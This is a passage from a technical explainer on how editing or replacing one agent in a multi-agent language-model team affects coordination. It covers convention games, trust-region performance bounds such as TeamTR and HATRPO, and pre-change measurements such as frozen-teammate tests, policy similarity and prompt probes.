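Even changes in wording affected how the models played Cat and Dog. When the signals were a red light and a blue light instead of "on" and "off", the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end the game immediately for 1 point.

Upgrading a model can have a similar effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer and generally more capable than GPT-5.2, removed the wall in only 6% to 11% of trials, depending on the reasoning setting. Raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning setting from low to high increased the rate from 0% to 74%. General ability is therefore a poor predictor of how a new model will treat an unfamiliar partner.

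### When models write the agents' code

A language model can also write a program that controls the players. Hayler and colleagues tested six programs from each of five models. Each program included code for both Alice and Bob, and they combined the Alice from one program with the Bob from another. The table shows average scores in Cat and Dog, first with the ordinary prompt and then with an added set of coordination rules, the remedy described below.

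| Alice and Bob come from | Ordinary prompt | With coordination rules |
|---|---|---|
| The same program | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Two programs by the same model | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| Programs by different models | −0.51 | 4.46 |

With the ordinary prompt, the self-play score was almost perfect because one program defined both sides of the code. That score did not predict the drop when the two sides came from different programs. Many programs paired "cat" with "on" and "dog" with "off", following the order in which they listed the words. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so they paired "cat" with "off". A rule based on alphabetical order can also give the opposite pairing in translation, because the German word for dog, *Hund*, comes before the word for cat, *Katze*.

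When the same model wrote both programs, scores varied widely by model. Gemini 3 Pro's programs scored 10 together, while Claude Opus 4.5's averaged −7.50. These figures are imprecise because they come from only three pairs of programs per model, but they show that a developer could break a team's coordination by asking the same model, with the same prompt, to rewrite the code for one role.

Shared language did help in a related game with cards numbered 1 and 2 and actions labelled A, B and C. The game had two equally good codes, each worth 10 points, and a safe option worth 8. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 points because most of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. Agents that ignore the labels would have to settle for the safe option. Labels can therefore help or harm a team, depending on whether they lead its agents to the same code or to different ones.

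### Shared rules for coordination

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose a coordination-friendly definition, a short set of general principles that independent developers would agree to put in their agents' prompts. It doesn't specify a code for any particular game. Their hand-written version rules out actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. To apply it, an agent checks whether it could replace its signal with an equivalent one, or swap the players' roles, without changing the game. If so, it should avoid the action.

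In Cat and Dog, this rules out both light codes and leaves the wall. Hayler and colleagues tested every pairing of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, with five games for each. With the definition, every pairing scored exactly 5. Without it, average scores ranged from −1 to 7. Examples of good coordination from other games worked less well, and some pairings still scored −1.

Following the definition lowers the scores of teams that already coordinate. Programs that followed it averaged 5.50 in self-play instead of 9.75, a loss of 4.25 points, but gained 4.97 points with programs by other models. On these averages, the definition raises the overall score only if more than about 46% of games are with a program by a different model. A co-trained team would rarely meet that condition. An untested compromise is to apply the definition only for a period after one member changes.

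The definition can also stop agents from building a convention when they have time to build one. In a ten-round version of the game, GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 points without the definition and exactly 50 with it, because the model then took the safe option every round. In another game, two players must cross a fragile bridge without standing on it together for too long. The definition raised Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate from 14% to 30%, as each player waited for the other to go first. Across all nine games, the definition reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It gave little help to code-writing agents outside Cat and Dog and one other game, and it did not raise scores in the small version of Hanabi.

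Hayler and colleagues also used a language model to search for better definitions by repeatedly rewriting them and testing the resulting programs. The version they found tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It is about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written one and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast.

### What happens when partners can talk?

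The players in Cat and Dog can't discuss what the light means. Language models can talk freely, which should make it easier to agree on a code, but they often fail to use conversation for that. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each received a map with about half the cells hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents could write whatever they liked to each other, but had to agree on every move. The score was the share of the shortest route they completed, with 1 for reaching the goal.

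Each model also solved the mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both partial maps. This separated the difficulty of combining the maps from the difficulty of working with a partner. Almost all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. In one conversation, two copies of Grok 3 used coordinates such as (1,2) without saying whether the row or the column came first. One copy meant the first number as the row, but the other read it as the column, so they disagreed about which cells were open.

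Unlike the Hanabi teams, mixed pairs of language models did not always score between the levels of their two members. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. Scores also depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 began, it spelled out a coordinate system and asked for the missing information. When it went second, it tended to copy its partner's vaguer style.

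Davidson and colleagues also replaced one agent partway through a conversation. In some runs, o3 started with a weaker model, and another copy of the weaker model then replaced o3. Even a single opening message from o3 improved the result substantially, though o3 had seen only its own half of the map. When two weak models started and o3 later replaced one of them, o3 helped less the longer the two had been talking.

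This experiment did replace an agent, though the models had not trained together. The team kept the coordinate system after o3 left because it was written in the conversation, where the new agent could read it, whereas replacing an agent removes any convention stored only in its weights.

However, a newcomer may not understand a team's conversation. *GlossoGen* (2026) gave teams of language models either a generous or a tight time limit for their messages. With plenty of time, they kept to ordinary English. Under the tight limit, teams generally failed unless they could discuss each round afterwards, and most failed even then. The successful teams developed codes that the paper argues most people would struggle to read. A replacement that knew only English would probably struggle too. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested teams on puzzles where each member has different information, and found that models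 can invent expressive codes but often fail to share them or keep them consistent.

### Prompted together or trained together

When language models are only prompted to work as a team, their conventions come from their earlier training, the prompt and the current conversation. Training them together also builds conventions into their weights. Starting a new conversation can clear an agreement that exists only in text, but it doesn't change the weights.

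Depending on the reward, joint training can also move models away from the long, plain descriptions that protected the GPT-5 pairs. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe images to a partner over repeated rounds. When training rewarded only success, messages grew 7% longer over a game. When it also favoured short messages, they became up to 41% shorter and success increased. A team that has to save tokens is therefore more likely to develop shorthand than one rewarded only for correct answers.

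Models can develop shorthand that outsiders understand. People could follow the shortened messages in these experiments, and the trained model formed new labels with each listener. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) also taught models to form conventions, using data from human conversations. Both methods train a general skill that a model can use with a new partner, whereas training one fixed team for a shared reward doesn't reward its members for staying understandable to others.

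Agents that communicate in natural language can still depend on a particular partner, as Zeng and colleagues found when they replaced their trained evaluator with a rule that accepted every answer. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) found further evidence in models trained to debate mathematics problems, where ordinary joint training gave lower cross-play scores than a method that makes agents more cautious about their partners.

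Results from prompted teams could overstate or understate the harm from changing one agent in a co-trained team. Cat and Dog tests agents with no shared history, so it probably overstates the harm from a light edit to an agent that already shares a code with its partner. The tangram game probably understates the harm, because its agents had no private code to lose. Joint training might make an agent's choices less sensitive to wording, or it might tie them to the exact prompts used in training. None of these experiments edited a prompt after training a team.

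## Can the loss from a change be bounded mathematically?

A developer can measure the effect of an edit by running the team again. A mathematical bound would put an upper limit on the possible loss beforehand, using only records of the old team and a measure of how much the edited agent's behaviour has changed. Such bounds exist for the case where one agent changes and its teammates stay the same. For teams that work over many turns, though, the limit is usually larger than the most the team could lose.

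### Return and advantage

The bounds use a version of the joint return in which later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t turns ahead by γᵗ:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π stands for the policies of the whole team. If γ is 0.9 and every reward lies between 0 and 1, J cannot exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

The advantage, A(s, a), is the return the old team can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual, minus the return it can expect if it acts as usual from the start. In the two-lever game, if one agent pulls B while its partner keeps to A, the return falls from 10 to 0, so the advantage of pulling B is −10. The advantage in any situation is zero when averaged over the old team's own choices.

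### An exact formula for the change in return

The performance difference lemma expresses the effect of a change in terms of advantages. If π is the old team and π′ is the team with one changed agent, then

J(π′) − J(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

The advantages are those of the old team, but the average is over the situations that the changed team visits and the actions it takes there. The weight of each situation is its occupancy, with later visits discounted:

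d(s) = (1 − γ)[P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …]

The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies of all situations add up to 1.

The proof uses V(s), the old team's expected return from situation s. The advantage of the action at turn t is, on average, rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). If we multiply this by γᵗ and add up all the turns, every V except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. This leaves the total discounted reward minus V(s₀), which averages to J(π′) − J(π) over runs of the changed team.

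The lemma is exact, but a developer cannot use it to forecast, because the changed team's occupancy is unknown until that team runs. The developer can instead use the old team's occupancy, which is available from its records. This gives an estimated gain, L, which has the same formula except that the situations come from the old team.

L includes any immediate clash with the old teammates, because the advantages were calculated with those teammates in place. If one lever-puller starts pulling B 10% of the time, L is −1. This is exactly what the team loses, because the game has only one turn and the change cannot lead the team into new situations. In longer tasks L can be wrong, because it gives too little weight to situations that the change makes more common.

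### How far can the occupancy move?

To limit this error, we need a measure of how much the agent has changed. The KL divergence between its old and new choices in one situation is

KL(old, new) = Σ old(a) · ln[old(a) / new(a)]

where old(a) and new(a) are the probabilities of action a, and the sum covers all actions. An agent that used to choose equally between two actions and now picks one of them 57% of the time has a KL divergence of about 0.01. The divergence is infinite if the new agent never takes an action that the old one sometimes took, as when a lever-puller switches completely from A to B. A trust region is a limit on this divergence, and the limit is its radius, δ.

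Xie and colleagues derive the next step for TeamTR, their training method for turn-taking teams of language models. Let f(s) be any quantity that depends on the situation and is never larger than F in size. Then the average of f under the new occupancy differs from its average under the old one by at most

[√2 · γ / (1 − γ)] · √D · F

where D is the agent's KL divergence, averaged over the situations that the old team visits.

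The proof starts from the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new action probabilities. If this distance is v in some situation, the probabilities of the possible next situations differ by at most 2v in total. Each difference can persist through all later turns, and the discounted effects add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ). The total variation distance is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality, so the limit can be written in terms of KL divergence.

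Combining this with the performance difference lemma gives TeamTR's bound for a single update. In the notation used earlier for a changed agent with its old teammates, it is

J(new, old) − J(old, old) ≥ L − √2 · γ · A_max · √δ / (1 − γ)² − ζ / (1 − γ)

- L is the estimated gain, calculated from runs of the old team.
- A_max is the largest size that any advantage can have.
- δ is the limit on the edited agent's average KL divergence.
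- ζ is the average error in the estimated advantages, since nobody can observe the true ones.

The middle term is the penalty for the shift in occupancy. The bound covers the total effect of the change without separating the gain in capability from the compatibility loss, so a developer can't use it to judge whether retraining the teammates would help.

### Why one agent's divergence is enough

A language-model team has an enormous number of possible joint actions, so comparing the old and new teams directly would be impractical. Fortunately, when only one agent changes, the team's KL divergence equals that agent's own. In any given situation, the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities. If agent 1 changes and agent 2 does not, then

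ln[π₁(a₁)π₂(a₂) / (π₁′(a₁)π₂(a₂))] = ln[π₁(a₁) / π₁′(a₁)]

The probabilities of the unchanged agents cancel, however many there are. In TeamTR, only one agent acts at a time, so the divergence is zero whenever an unchanged agent acts.

A developer therefore only has to compare two versions of one network, using situations recorded from the whole team. For a language model, the divergence of a message is the average sum of the divergences of its tokens. Xie and colleagues estimate it by adding up the differences in log-probability over the tokens the old version wrote. If the limit for a whole message is 0.01, the divergence in a 1,000-token message can average at most 0.00001 per token.

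The divergence doesn't show whether teammates rely on the behaviour that changed. Raising the probability of one option from 50% to 57% gives the same KL divergence whether the agent is choosing between two greetings or between "approve" and "reject". L can reflect the immediate difference between these cases, but the penalty is the same for both.

### The earlier bound of Kuba and colleagues

TeamTR builds on a result for multi-agent teams from five years earlier. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended a single-agent bound to cooperative teams and used it to develop a training method called HATRPO. Their bound has one term for each agent that changes. When only one does, it becomes

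J(new, old) − J(old, old) ≥ L − 4γ · A_max · D_max / (1 − γ)²

D_max is the edited agent's largest KL divergence in any situation. This version assumes exact advantages, so it has no ζ. Its penalty is proportional to the divergence, while TeamTR's is proportional to the square root of the divergence. Making the divergence 100 times smaller therefore cuts this penalty by a factor of 100, but TeamTR's by only a factor of 10.

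The old agent's choices have an average advantage of zero, so if the new agent behaves almost identically in some situation, its average advantage there must be close to zero too. The difference arises because the bound of Kuba and colleagues uses this fact, while TeamTR's allows for an average as large as A_max in every situation. However, TeamTR has to limit only the average divergence, which is much easier to measure than the largest one.

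Kuba and colleagues also show why a developer should not approve two changes separately and then make both. In their example, two agents each choose a number, and the reward is the product of the two numbers. At first, agent 1's choices average −0.25 and agent 2's average 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. The trust region lets each agent move its average by 1. The expected reward rises to 0.1875 if only agent 1 raises its average to 0.75, or if only agent 2 lowers its average to −0.75. If both agents make these changes, it falls to −0.5625.

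Their solution is to update the agents one at a time and judge each update against the team as it is after the previous updates. After agent 1 moves to 0.75, agent 2 does better by moving up to 1.25, and the reward becomes about 0.94. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) develops the same theory more fully. TeamTR also collects new runs after each update, because reusing old runs across several updates adds a further penalty.

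### What the numbers come to

Suppose that γ is 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, no advantage is larger than 1, and the KL radius is 0.01, the setting that Xie and colleagues used for TeamTR. The penalty is then

√2 × 0.9 × 1 × √0.01 / 0.1² ≈ 12.7

The largest possible return is 10, so no team could lose 12.7 and the guarantee is uninformative. The radius would have to be about 0.00006 to bring the penalty down to 1. These figures also assume a smaller advantage than the general limit given by Xie and colleagues, which would be 20 here and would raise the penalty from 12.7 to about 255.

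The result depends heavily on the discount:

| Discount γ | Largest return | Penalty at a radius of 0.01 | Radius for a penalty of one-tenth of the largest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.7 | 0.00006 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400 | 0.0000005 |

A smaller radius lowers the maximum loss that TeamTR's bound allows, but the bound still cannot certify an improvement at these higher discounts. Apart from estimation error, L can never exceed A_max√(2δ) / (1 − γ), because a small change in an agent's choices can produce only a small gain. With the numbers above, this ceiling is 1.41. The penalty is γ / (1 − γ) times the ceiling, a factor that is 9 here and does not depend on the radius. When γ is above 0.5, the penalty exceeds the ceiling, so the right-hand side of the bound is negative for any change.

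The bound of Kuba and colleagues is tighter if the edited agent stays within the limit in every situation. With a largest divergence of 0.01, its penalty is 3.6, and at about 0.003 the penalty falls to 1. Below about 0.0015, the bound could in principle certify an improvement. But at a discount of 0.99 and a largest divergence of 0.01, the penalty is 396, again far more than the team could lose.

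The same difficulty arises in research on single language models. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning for these models usually applies no discount, so γ is 1 and the penalty becomes infinite. It derives bounds that use the number of tokens in place of 1 / (1 − γ). This evidence is indirect because it concerns one model writing a long answer, but each token plays a similar part to a turn in a team.

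Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how far off the estimated gain could be for an answer of 4,096 tokens. They assumed a maximum divergence of 0.0001 per token and a maximum reward of 1. The standard bound allows an error of 1,677. Their best new bounds reduce this to 8.2, or to 4.1 if the total variation distance is also known, but even 4.1 is more than the maximum reward.

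According to *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), changes to early tokens affect more of the remaining text, so training should limit them more strictly. By the same reasoning, changing the agent that speaks first in a team is probably riskier than making an equally large change to the one that speaks last.

### A rare signal that reverses

TeamTR limits the average divergence, which can be tiny even when an agent has reversed an important signal. For example, an observer might watch a machine and send "run" or "stop" to an operator that always obeys. The machine overheats in one turn out of 100,000, and the old observer sends "stop" in 99% of those turns. After an edit meant to improve something else, the observer sends "stop" in only 1% of them and behaves as before in every other situation.

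When the machine overheats, the KL divergence between the old and new observers is 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5. Averaged over all turns, it is 0.000045, so the edit is within TeamTR's limit of 0.01 and would also be within the strict limit of 0.00006.

TeamTR's theorem is still correct in this case. Suppose the team earns 1 point per turn while the machine works, stopping loses no points, and a missed warning destroys the machine for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, each missed warning loses 9 points of future reward. By the performance difference lemma, the edit lowers the return by about 10 × 0.00001 × 0.98 × 9, or 0.0009 points out of 10. The return hardly changes because overheating is rare. But across many machines, the edit would raise the share of warnings the observer misses from 1% to 99%. If the reward reflected the true harm of a disaster, A_max would be much larger, and so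 would the penalty.

In their work on trust region masking, Li and colleagues prove that, in general, a limit on the average divergence can't guarantee any limit on the worst case. In their example, the divergence is 1 in one context, which has probability p, and zero in all others. As p shrinks towards zero, so does the total expected divergence, but the largest divergence remains 1.

A limit on the worst-case divergence would catch the reversed signal. *SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound with the same penalty as TeamTR's, but uses the largest divergence in any situation. The edited observer's divergence of 4.5 is 450 times a limit of 0.01, so SAT's rule would reject the edit.

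In practice, SAT estimates the divergence in only a sample of situations and requires a high quantile to stay within the limit, so a small share of situations may exceed it. A situation as rare as the overheating machine could easily fall in that share or be missing from the sample. A random sample of 10,000 turns has only about a 10% chance of including such a situation. To find such a reversal, a developer has to know which rare situations matter and test them on purpose.

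### Does the logged bound track real improvement?

Xie and colleagues also tested whether TeamTR's bound is informative during training. They trained three agents in stages, updating each agent once per stage, and put the logged gains, divergences and estimation errors into the formula to compute what they call a certificate. On AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, the cumulative certificate stayed below the cumulative measured improvement by a consistent gap.

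They describe the certificate as "a training diagnostic rather than a literal per-stage guarantee", mainly because two of its inputs are approximate. The estimation error, ζ, depends on unobservable true advantages, so they substitute a proxy based on errors they can measure. The proxy made up 18% of the total penalty on average, and at least 45% in the highest tenth of cases. They also estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens. When they recalculated it with half of the tokens, 2.4% of the updates close to the limit moved from one side of it to the other, and with a quarter, 5.7% did.

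The abstract on the conference page similarly calls the logged quantity a ["practical certificate proxy"]. Xie and colleagues prove the bounds at "population level", meaning for exact averages rather than averages over a limited number of runs. A version for limited data also subtracts an allowance for sampling error. In the example with a discount of 0.9, this allowance would add about 0.9 points to the penalty with 1,000 independent groups of runs and 95% confidence, before any correction for clipped probability ratios.

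The match between the two curves is weaker evidence than it appears, because any two totals that mostly rise will seem to track each other. As explained earlier, an exact certificate also could not keep rising if the discount were above 0.5, and Xie and colleagues do not report the discount they used. They rescale advantages by the spread of returns within each group before calculating the gains, so the logged gains are not in the same units as accuracy. The certificate may still help identify a training stage that has gone wrong, but it does not reliably quantify the loss from an edit.

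Limiting the size of updates helped in training, even though the formal guarantee was weak. On the 2024 problems from the same competition, three 8-billion-parameter agents reached 88.1% accuracy with a radius of 0.01, compared with 75.1% with a radius of 0.1 and 68.3% with no limit. A radius of 0.001 gave only 82.5%, probably because the agents learned too slowly. A radius small enough for a useful guarantee could therefore prevent much of the improvement the developer wanted.

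### What the bound assumes

TeamTR's theorem applies when exactly one agent acts at each step. Xie and colleagues note that it does not directly cover agents that write at the same time or make overlapping tool calls. SAT's version allows several agents to act at once if each chooses independently given the current situation.

TeamTR also treats the router, the program that decides which agent acts next, as a fixed part of the environment. The router may respond to what the edited agent writes, but its rules must stay the same. The tasks must also stay the same, because if users send different requests after the edit, records of the old team no longer give the right occupancy.

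The bound also requires the teammates' policies to stay fixed. The teammates can still react differently to the edited agent's new messages, because the occupancy shift includes those reactions. If they keep learning, the bound needs additional terms for the changes in their policies. The old and new versions of the edited agent must also choose from the same set of actions. For language models, this means using the same token vocabulary, which may not be the case when the replacement comes from another developer.

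Finally, the developer has to know the reward, and the bound limits only the loss of that reward. If an edited agent stops making a safety check that the reward does not measure, the true return and L could both stay the same, and the theorem would correctly indicate no loss. The KL divergence doesn't depend on the reward, so it may still show that the agent's behaviour has changed, but it can't show whether anyone needed the check.

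## Which measurements taken before a change forecast its effects?

Since the mathematical bounds are usually too loose to help, developers have to rely on measurements. They can run the new agent with saved copies of its teammates, compare its behaviour with the old agent's, make small trial edits, or trace how one agent's actions affect the others. These methods need different inputs and answer different questions:

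| Method | What the developer needs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-teammate test | The new agent, copies of its teammates and a set of tasks | The return of the changed team on those tasks |
| Policy similarity | Both versions of the agent and records of the team at work | How often the two versions act alike |
| Small probes | The old team, a set of tasks and some trial edits | How strongly the team's score responds to changes in each agent |
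| Causal tracing | Records of the old team and a causal model of the task | How much of an action's effect passes through other agents |

A developer can use small probes and causal tracing before building the new agent. Only the frozen-teammate test measures the changed team's return.

### Running the new agent with frozen teammates

A frozen teammate is a saved copy whose weights and prompt no longer change. The developer runs the old team on a set of tasks, swaps in the new agent while keeping its teammates frozen, and reruns the same tasks. The difference between the two scores estimates J(new, old) − J(old, old), the effect of the change on the existing team. Using the same random seeds in both runs reduces noise.

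If the teammates also stay frozen after release, the test uses the same team that will be deployed. Zeng and colleagues did this when they replaced a trained evaluator and left its generator unchanged. The Hanabi planning method also tested each fine-tuned policy this way before using it.

For games with two players, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two trained pairs as an average over both ways of mixing them:

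XP(π₁, π₂) = ½ [J(π₁¹, π₂²) + J(π₂¹, π₁²)]

The subscript gives the pair and the superscript gives the player's position. A developer who changes only the agent in the first position needs just one of these two terms, and averaging them could hide a loss. In the maze experiments of Davidson and colleagues, a pair's score depended on which model spoke first.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) divides the cross-play scores by the self-play scores to measure how similar two pairs are:

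s = [J(π₁¹, π₂²) + J(π₂¹, π₁²)] / [J(π₁¹, π₁²) + J(π₂¹, π₂²)]

In the two-lever game, a match earns the old pair 10 points, and the retrained agent's better technique raises this to 11. If that agent always pulls B and its own partner does too, s is 0. If it instead pulls A three-quarters of the time, its best partner still pulls A, and it averages 0.75 × 11 = 8.25 points with either that partner or its old teammate. The top and bottom of the fraction are then both 10 + 8.25, so s is 1, even though the old team's return would fall from 10 to 8.25. The ratio helps to detect a compatibility loss, but a developer also needs to measure the difference in the team's return.

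A test result applies to the exact network the developer tested. Retraining an agent with the same code can produce a different partner, as Wolski and colleagues found when they trained agents for a cooperative game called Yokai. They used 22 versions of the training code for Other-Play, a method designed to help independently trained agents work together. The versions differed in details such as the number of network layers and the learning-rate schedule. In one version, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents than the rest. A developer who tested one of the five better agents and then released a newly trained agent could easily release a weak one.

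The main question was whether testing different seeds of one version can replace testing agents built by different developers. With 11 versions excluded for low self-play scores, the average cross-play score was 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions, a difference well within the margin of error. Testing seeds of one version, which takes less work, was therefore enough in this case. But the result covers one game and one training method, and that method discourages private conventions, so it may not hold for ordinary co-trained teams.

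### When frozen copies mislead

The test measures only the immediate effect of a change, so it can forecast wrongly if the teammates keep learning after release. In the two-lever game, it would record a total failure for the agent that switched to B, even if the teammate would soon learn to pull B too. A team could also pass the test and get worse later, as its members adapt to a weakness in the new agent.

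Copies of human teammates are less reliable. A developer can't save a copy of a person, so researchers often use a human proxy, a network trained to imitate recorded human play. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) warns that an agent trained against such a proxy can exploit it and get a score that doesn't reflect how well it plays with people. The paper therefore evaluated such agents in games with human players. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) says that proxies also don't represent the diversity of human players.

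If the frozen copies are the real teammates, the new agent should adapt to them. The result becomes misleading when someone later updates those teammates, or when the developer has tuned the agent on the test tasks.

The test also covers only the situations that arise while it runs, so it would probably miss a rare reversal like that of the overheating warning. If the developer records only the return, the test can't reveal a change that leaves the return the same, such as an evaluator no longer rejecting wrong answers.

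### Comparing the new policy with the old one

A new agent that acts much like the old one should work well with the same teammates. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in Hanabi. It defined conditional policy similarity as the probability that an agent's training partner and new partner would choose the same action in situations that arise when the agent plays with the new partner.

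The similarity between the new partner and the training partner was estimated from games the agent played with the new partner. Every situation in which the new partner had to act was recorded and then given to the training partner. The similarity is the fraction of these situations in which the training partner chose the same action, so agreement on 870 of 1,000 decisions gives a similarity of 0.87.

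Yu and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three learning algorithms (IQL, VDN and SAD) and paired the 30 agents in all 900 possible ways, with 10,000 games per pairing. Scores rose almost linearly with similarity. The correlation ranged from 0.874 for IQL agents to 0.905 for SAD agents. Squared, these figures mean that similarity accounted for 76% to 82% of the variation in scores. The 900 pairings are not independent, because they come from only 30 agents.

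This strong correlation is less useful for forecasting than it seems, because calculating similarity this way requires running the new agent with its teammates, which already gives the score. A real forecast would use records of the old team to compare what the old agent did with what the new agent would have done in the same situations. Xie and colleagues make roughly this comparison before a swap, training the new model to match the old one on situations sampled from the current team's work. Yu and colleagues did not test whether similarity measured on old records predicts scores, and such records leave out any new situations that the new agent would create.

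Their agents also came from separate training runs, so similarity varied widely. A light edit might leave similarity above 0.95, and the correlation between similarity and scores across the whole range may not hold within such a narrow band. The measure gives every decision equal weight, so two Hanabi agents could agree on 99% of their decisions and still differ on a hint that makes the team lose a life.

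### Similarity between language models

Language models rarely write exactly the same message, so counting identical actions doesn't work well for them. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' internal activity instead. The researchers gave 23 open-weight models the same texts and recorded the activity of each layer at the end of each text. They then used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how far texts that produced similar activity in one model also did so in another. A developer could calculate CKA before the models interact.

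Potter and colleagues had all 276 pairs, including each model with itself, play four games that reward cooperation. Their statistical model allowed for some models being better players than others. It estimated how much each outcome would rise if similarity went from 0 to 1, with similarity measured on Wikipedia text:

| Game | Estimated rise in the outcome |
|---|---|
| Guess a partner's secret word from a one-word hint | 88.2% |
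| Contribute to a shared fund | 34.8% |
| Divide a dollar without demanding more than a dollar in total | 29.9% |
| Choose a number close to two-thirds of the players' average | 4.5% |

Similarity mattered least in the number game, where the only equilibrium is for both players to choose zero. A player can work this out without knowing its partner's habits. This fits Shih and colleagues' distinction between behaviour that follows from the rules and behaviour that depends on a convention. A similarity score is probably most informative for tasks with several equally good solutions.

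The results also suggest that developers should measure similarity instead of judging it from a model's name. Models from the same family tended to be more similar, but the lowest similarity score, 0.106, was between two sizes of Gemma 3.

In four writing tasks, more similar pairs of models produced fewer distinct answers, with no clear difference in quality. Choosing a replacement model because it is similar to the other members could therefore reduce the variety of ideas in a team that relies on that variety.

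This evidence is indirect, because the models had not trained together and nobody changed a member of an existing pair. In two of the games, the players' interests also partly conflicted. A CKA score calculated on a fixed set of texts doesn't change when a prompt is edited, because the weights, and therefore the activity on those texts, stay the same. GPT-5.2 would get the same score before and after the one-statement edit that made it abandon the safe option in the Cat and Dog game.

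### Probing each agent with small changes

A developer may want to know which agent to change before working on a new version of any of them. *IF-MAP* estimates this by making small changes to each agent's prompt and measuring how the whole workflow responds. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model writes up to ten variants of one agent's prompt. Each variant keeps the agent's role and output format but changes something else, for example by adding a check or clarifying an ambiguous instruction.
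2. The developer runs the whole workflow with each variant, leaving the other agents unchanged, and records how much the loss rises or falls. The loss is 1 minus the task score.
3. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that the difference between a variant and the original has a direction and a size. Dividing the change in loss by this size gives the response per unit of change.
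4. Ridge regression, a way of fitting a linear model that discourages extreme values, finds the vector g that best predicts these responses from the directions.
5. The length of g, written ‖g‖, becomes the agent's score. The developer repeats the process for every agent and ranks them by score.

In this linear model, a small prompt change δ changes the loss by g · δ, and the largest predicted reduction in loss for a change of size r is r‖g‖. For example, if g = (0.3, −0.4), then ‖g‖ = 0.5. The best change of size 0.1 is (−0.06, 0.08), which should reduce the loss by 0.05.

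A change of the same size in the opposite direction, (0.06, −0.08), should increase the loss by 0.05. The score therefore measures how sensitive the team is to changes in an agent. Under the linear model, it sets the same limit on the possible harm as on the possible benefit, so a high score could be a reason either to improve an agent or to leave it alone.

### How well do the probes rank agents?

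*IF-MAP* tested its rankings on six workflows for coding, question answering and mathematics, each with two to five agents. It improved each agent separately, then compared the ranking by actual gain with the ranking by score. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two rankings match exactly, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Average agreement was 0.741 when the improvement was a better prompt. With a stronger model instead, agreement ranged from 0.708 to 0.804 across five replacement models. Optimising the top-ranked agent's prompt raised the task score by 3.81 percentage points on average, compared with 1.85 for an agent chosen at random. Upgrading the top-ranked agent's model raised the score by 7.62 to 16.42 points, depending on the new model, compared with 3.81 to 8.62 for an agent chosen at random.

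The rankings depended on having enough probes:

| Variants per agent | Agreement, better prompts | Agreement, stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.178 |
| 5 | 0.415 | 0.304 |
| Up to 10 | 0.741 | 0.778 |

One workflow has only two agents, so its ranking is either completely right or completely wrong. It was right every time, and excluding this workflow lowers the average for prompt optimisation from 0.741 to about 0.69. A simpler score, the average size of the change in loss, ranked agents slightly better for prompt optimisation, at 0.774, although the agents it ranked first gained a little less. For this purpose, measuring the whole workflow's response seems to matter more than fitting a linear model to it.

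These results are only indirect evidence about side effects in co-trained teams, because the agents in these workflows had prompts designed to work together but were not trained together. *IF-MAP* also ranks agents by how much the team gains from improving them, and did not test whether the scores predict which changes cause harm.

Some of the improvements lowered the team's score. Optimising the prompt of the agent that formats final answers lowered one workflow's score by about 1.0 point, although the optimiser had kept only revisions that passed checks on separate problems. In the mathematics workflow, the score fell by 1.4 points when the agent that combines candidate answers was upgraded to Qwen3-32B, but rose by 4.2 when it was upgraded to DeepSeek-V3.2. The 1.4-point loss is fewer than two of the 121 test problems, so it could be noise. The agent's *IF-MAP* score was the same for both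 upgrades because it doesn't depend on the replacement model.

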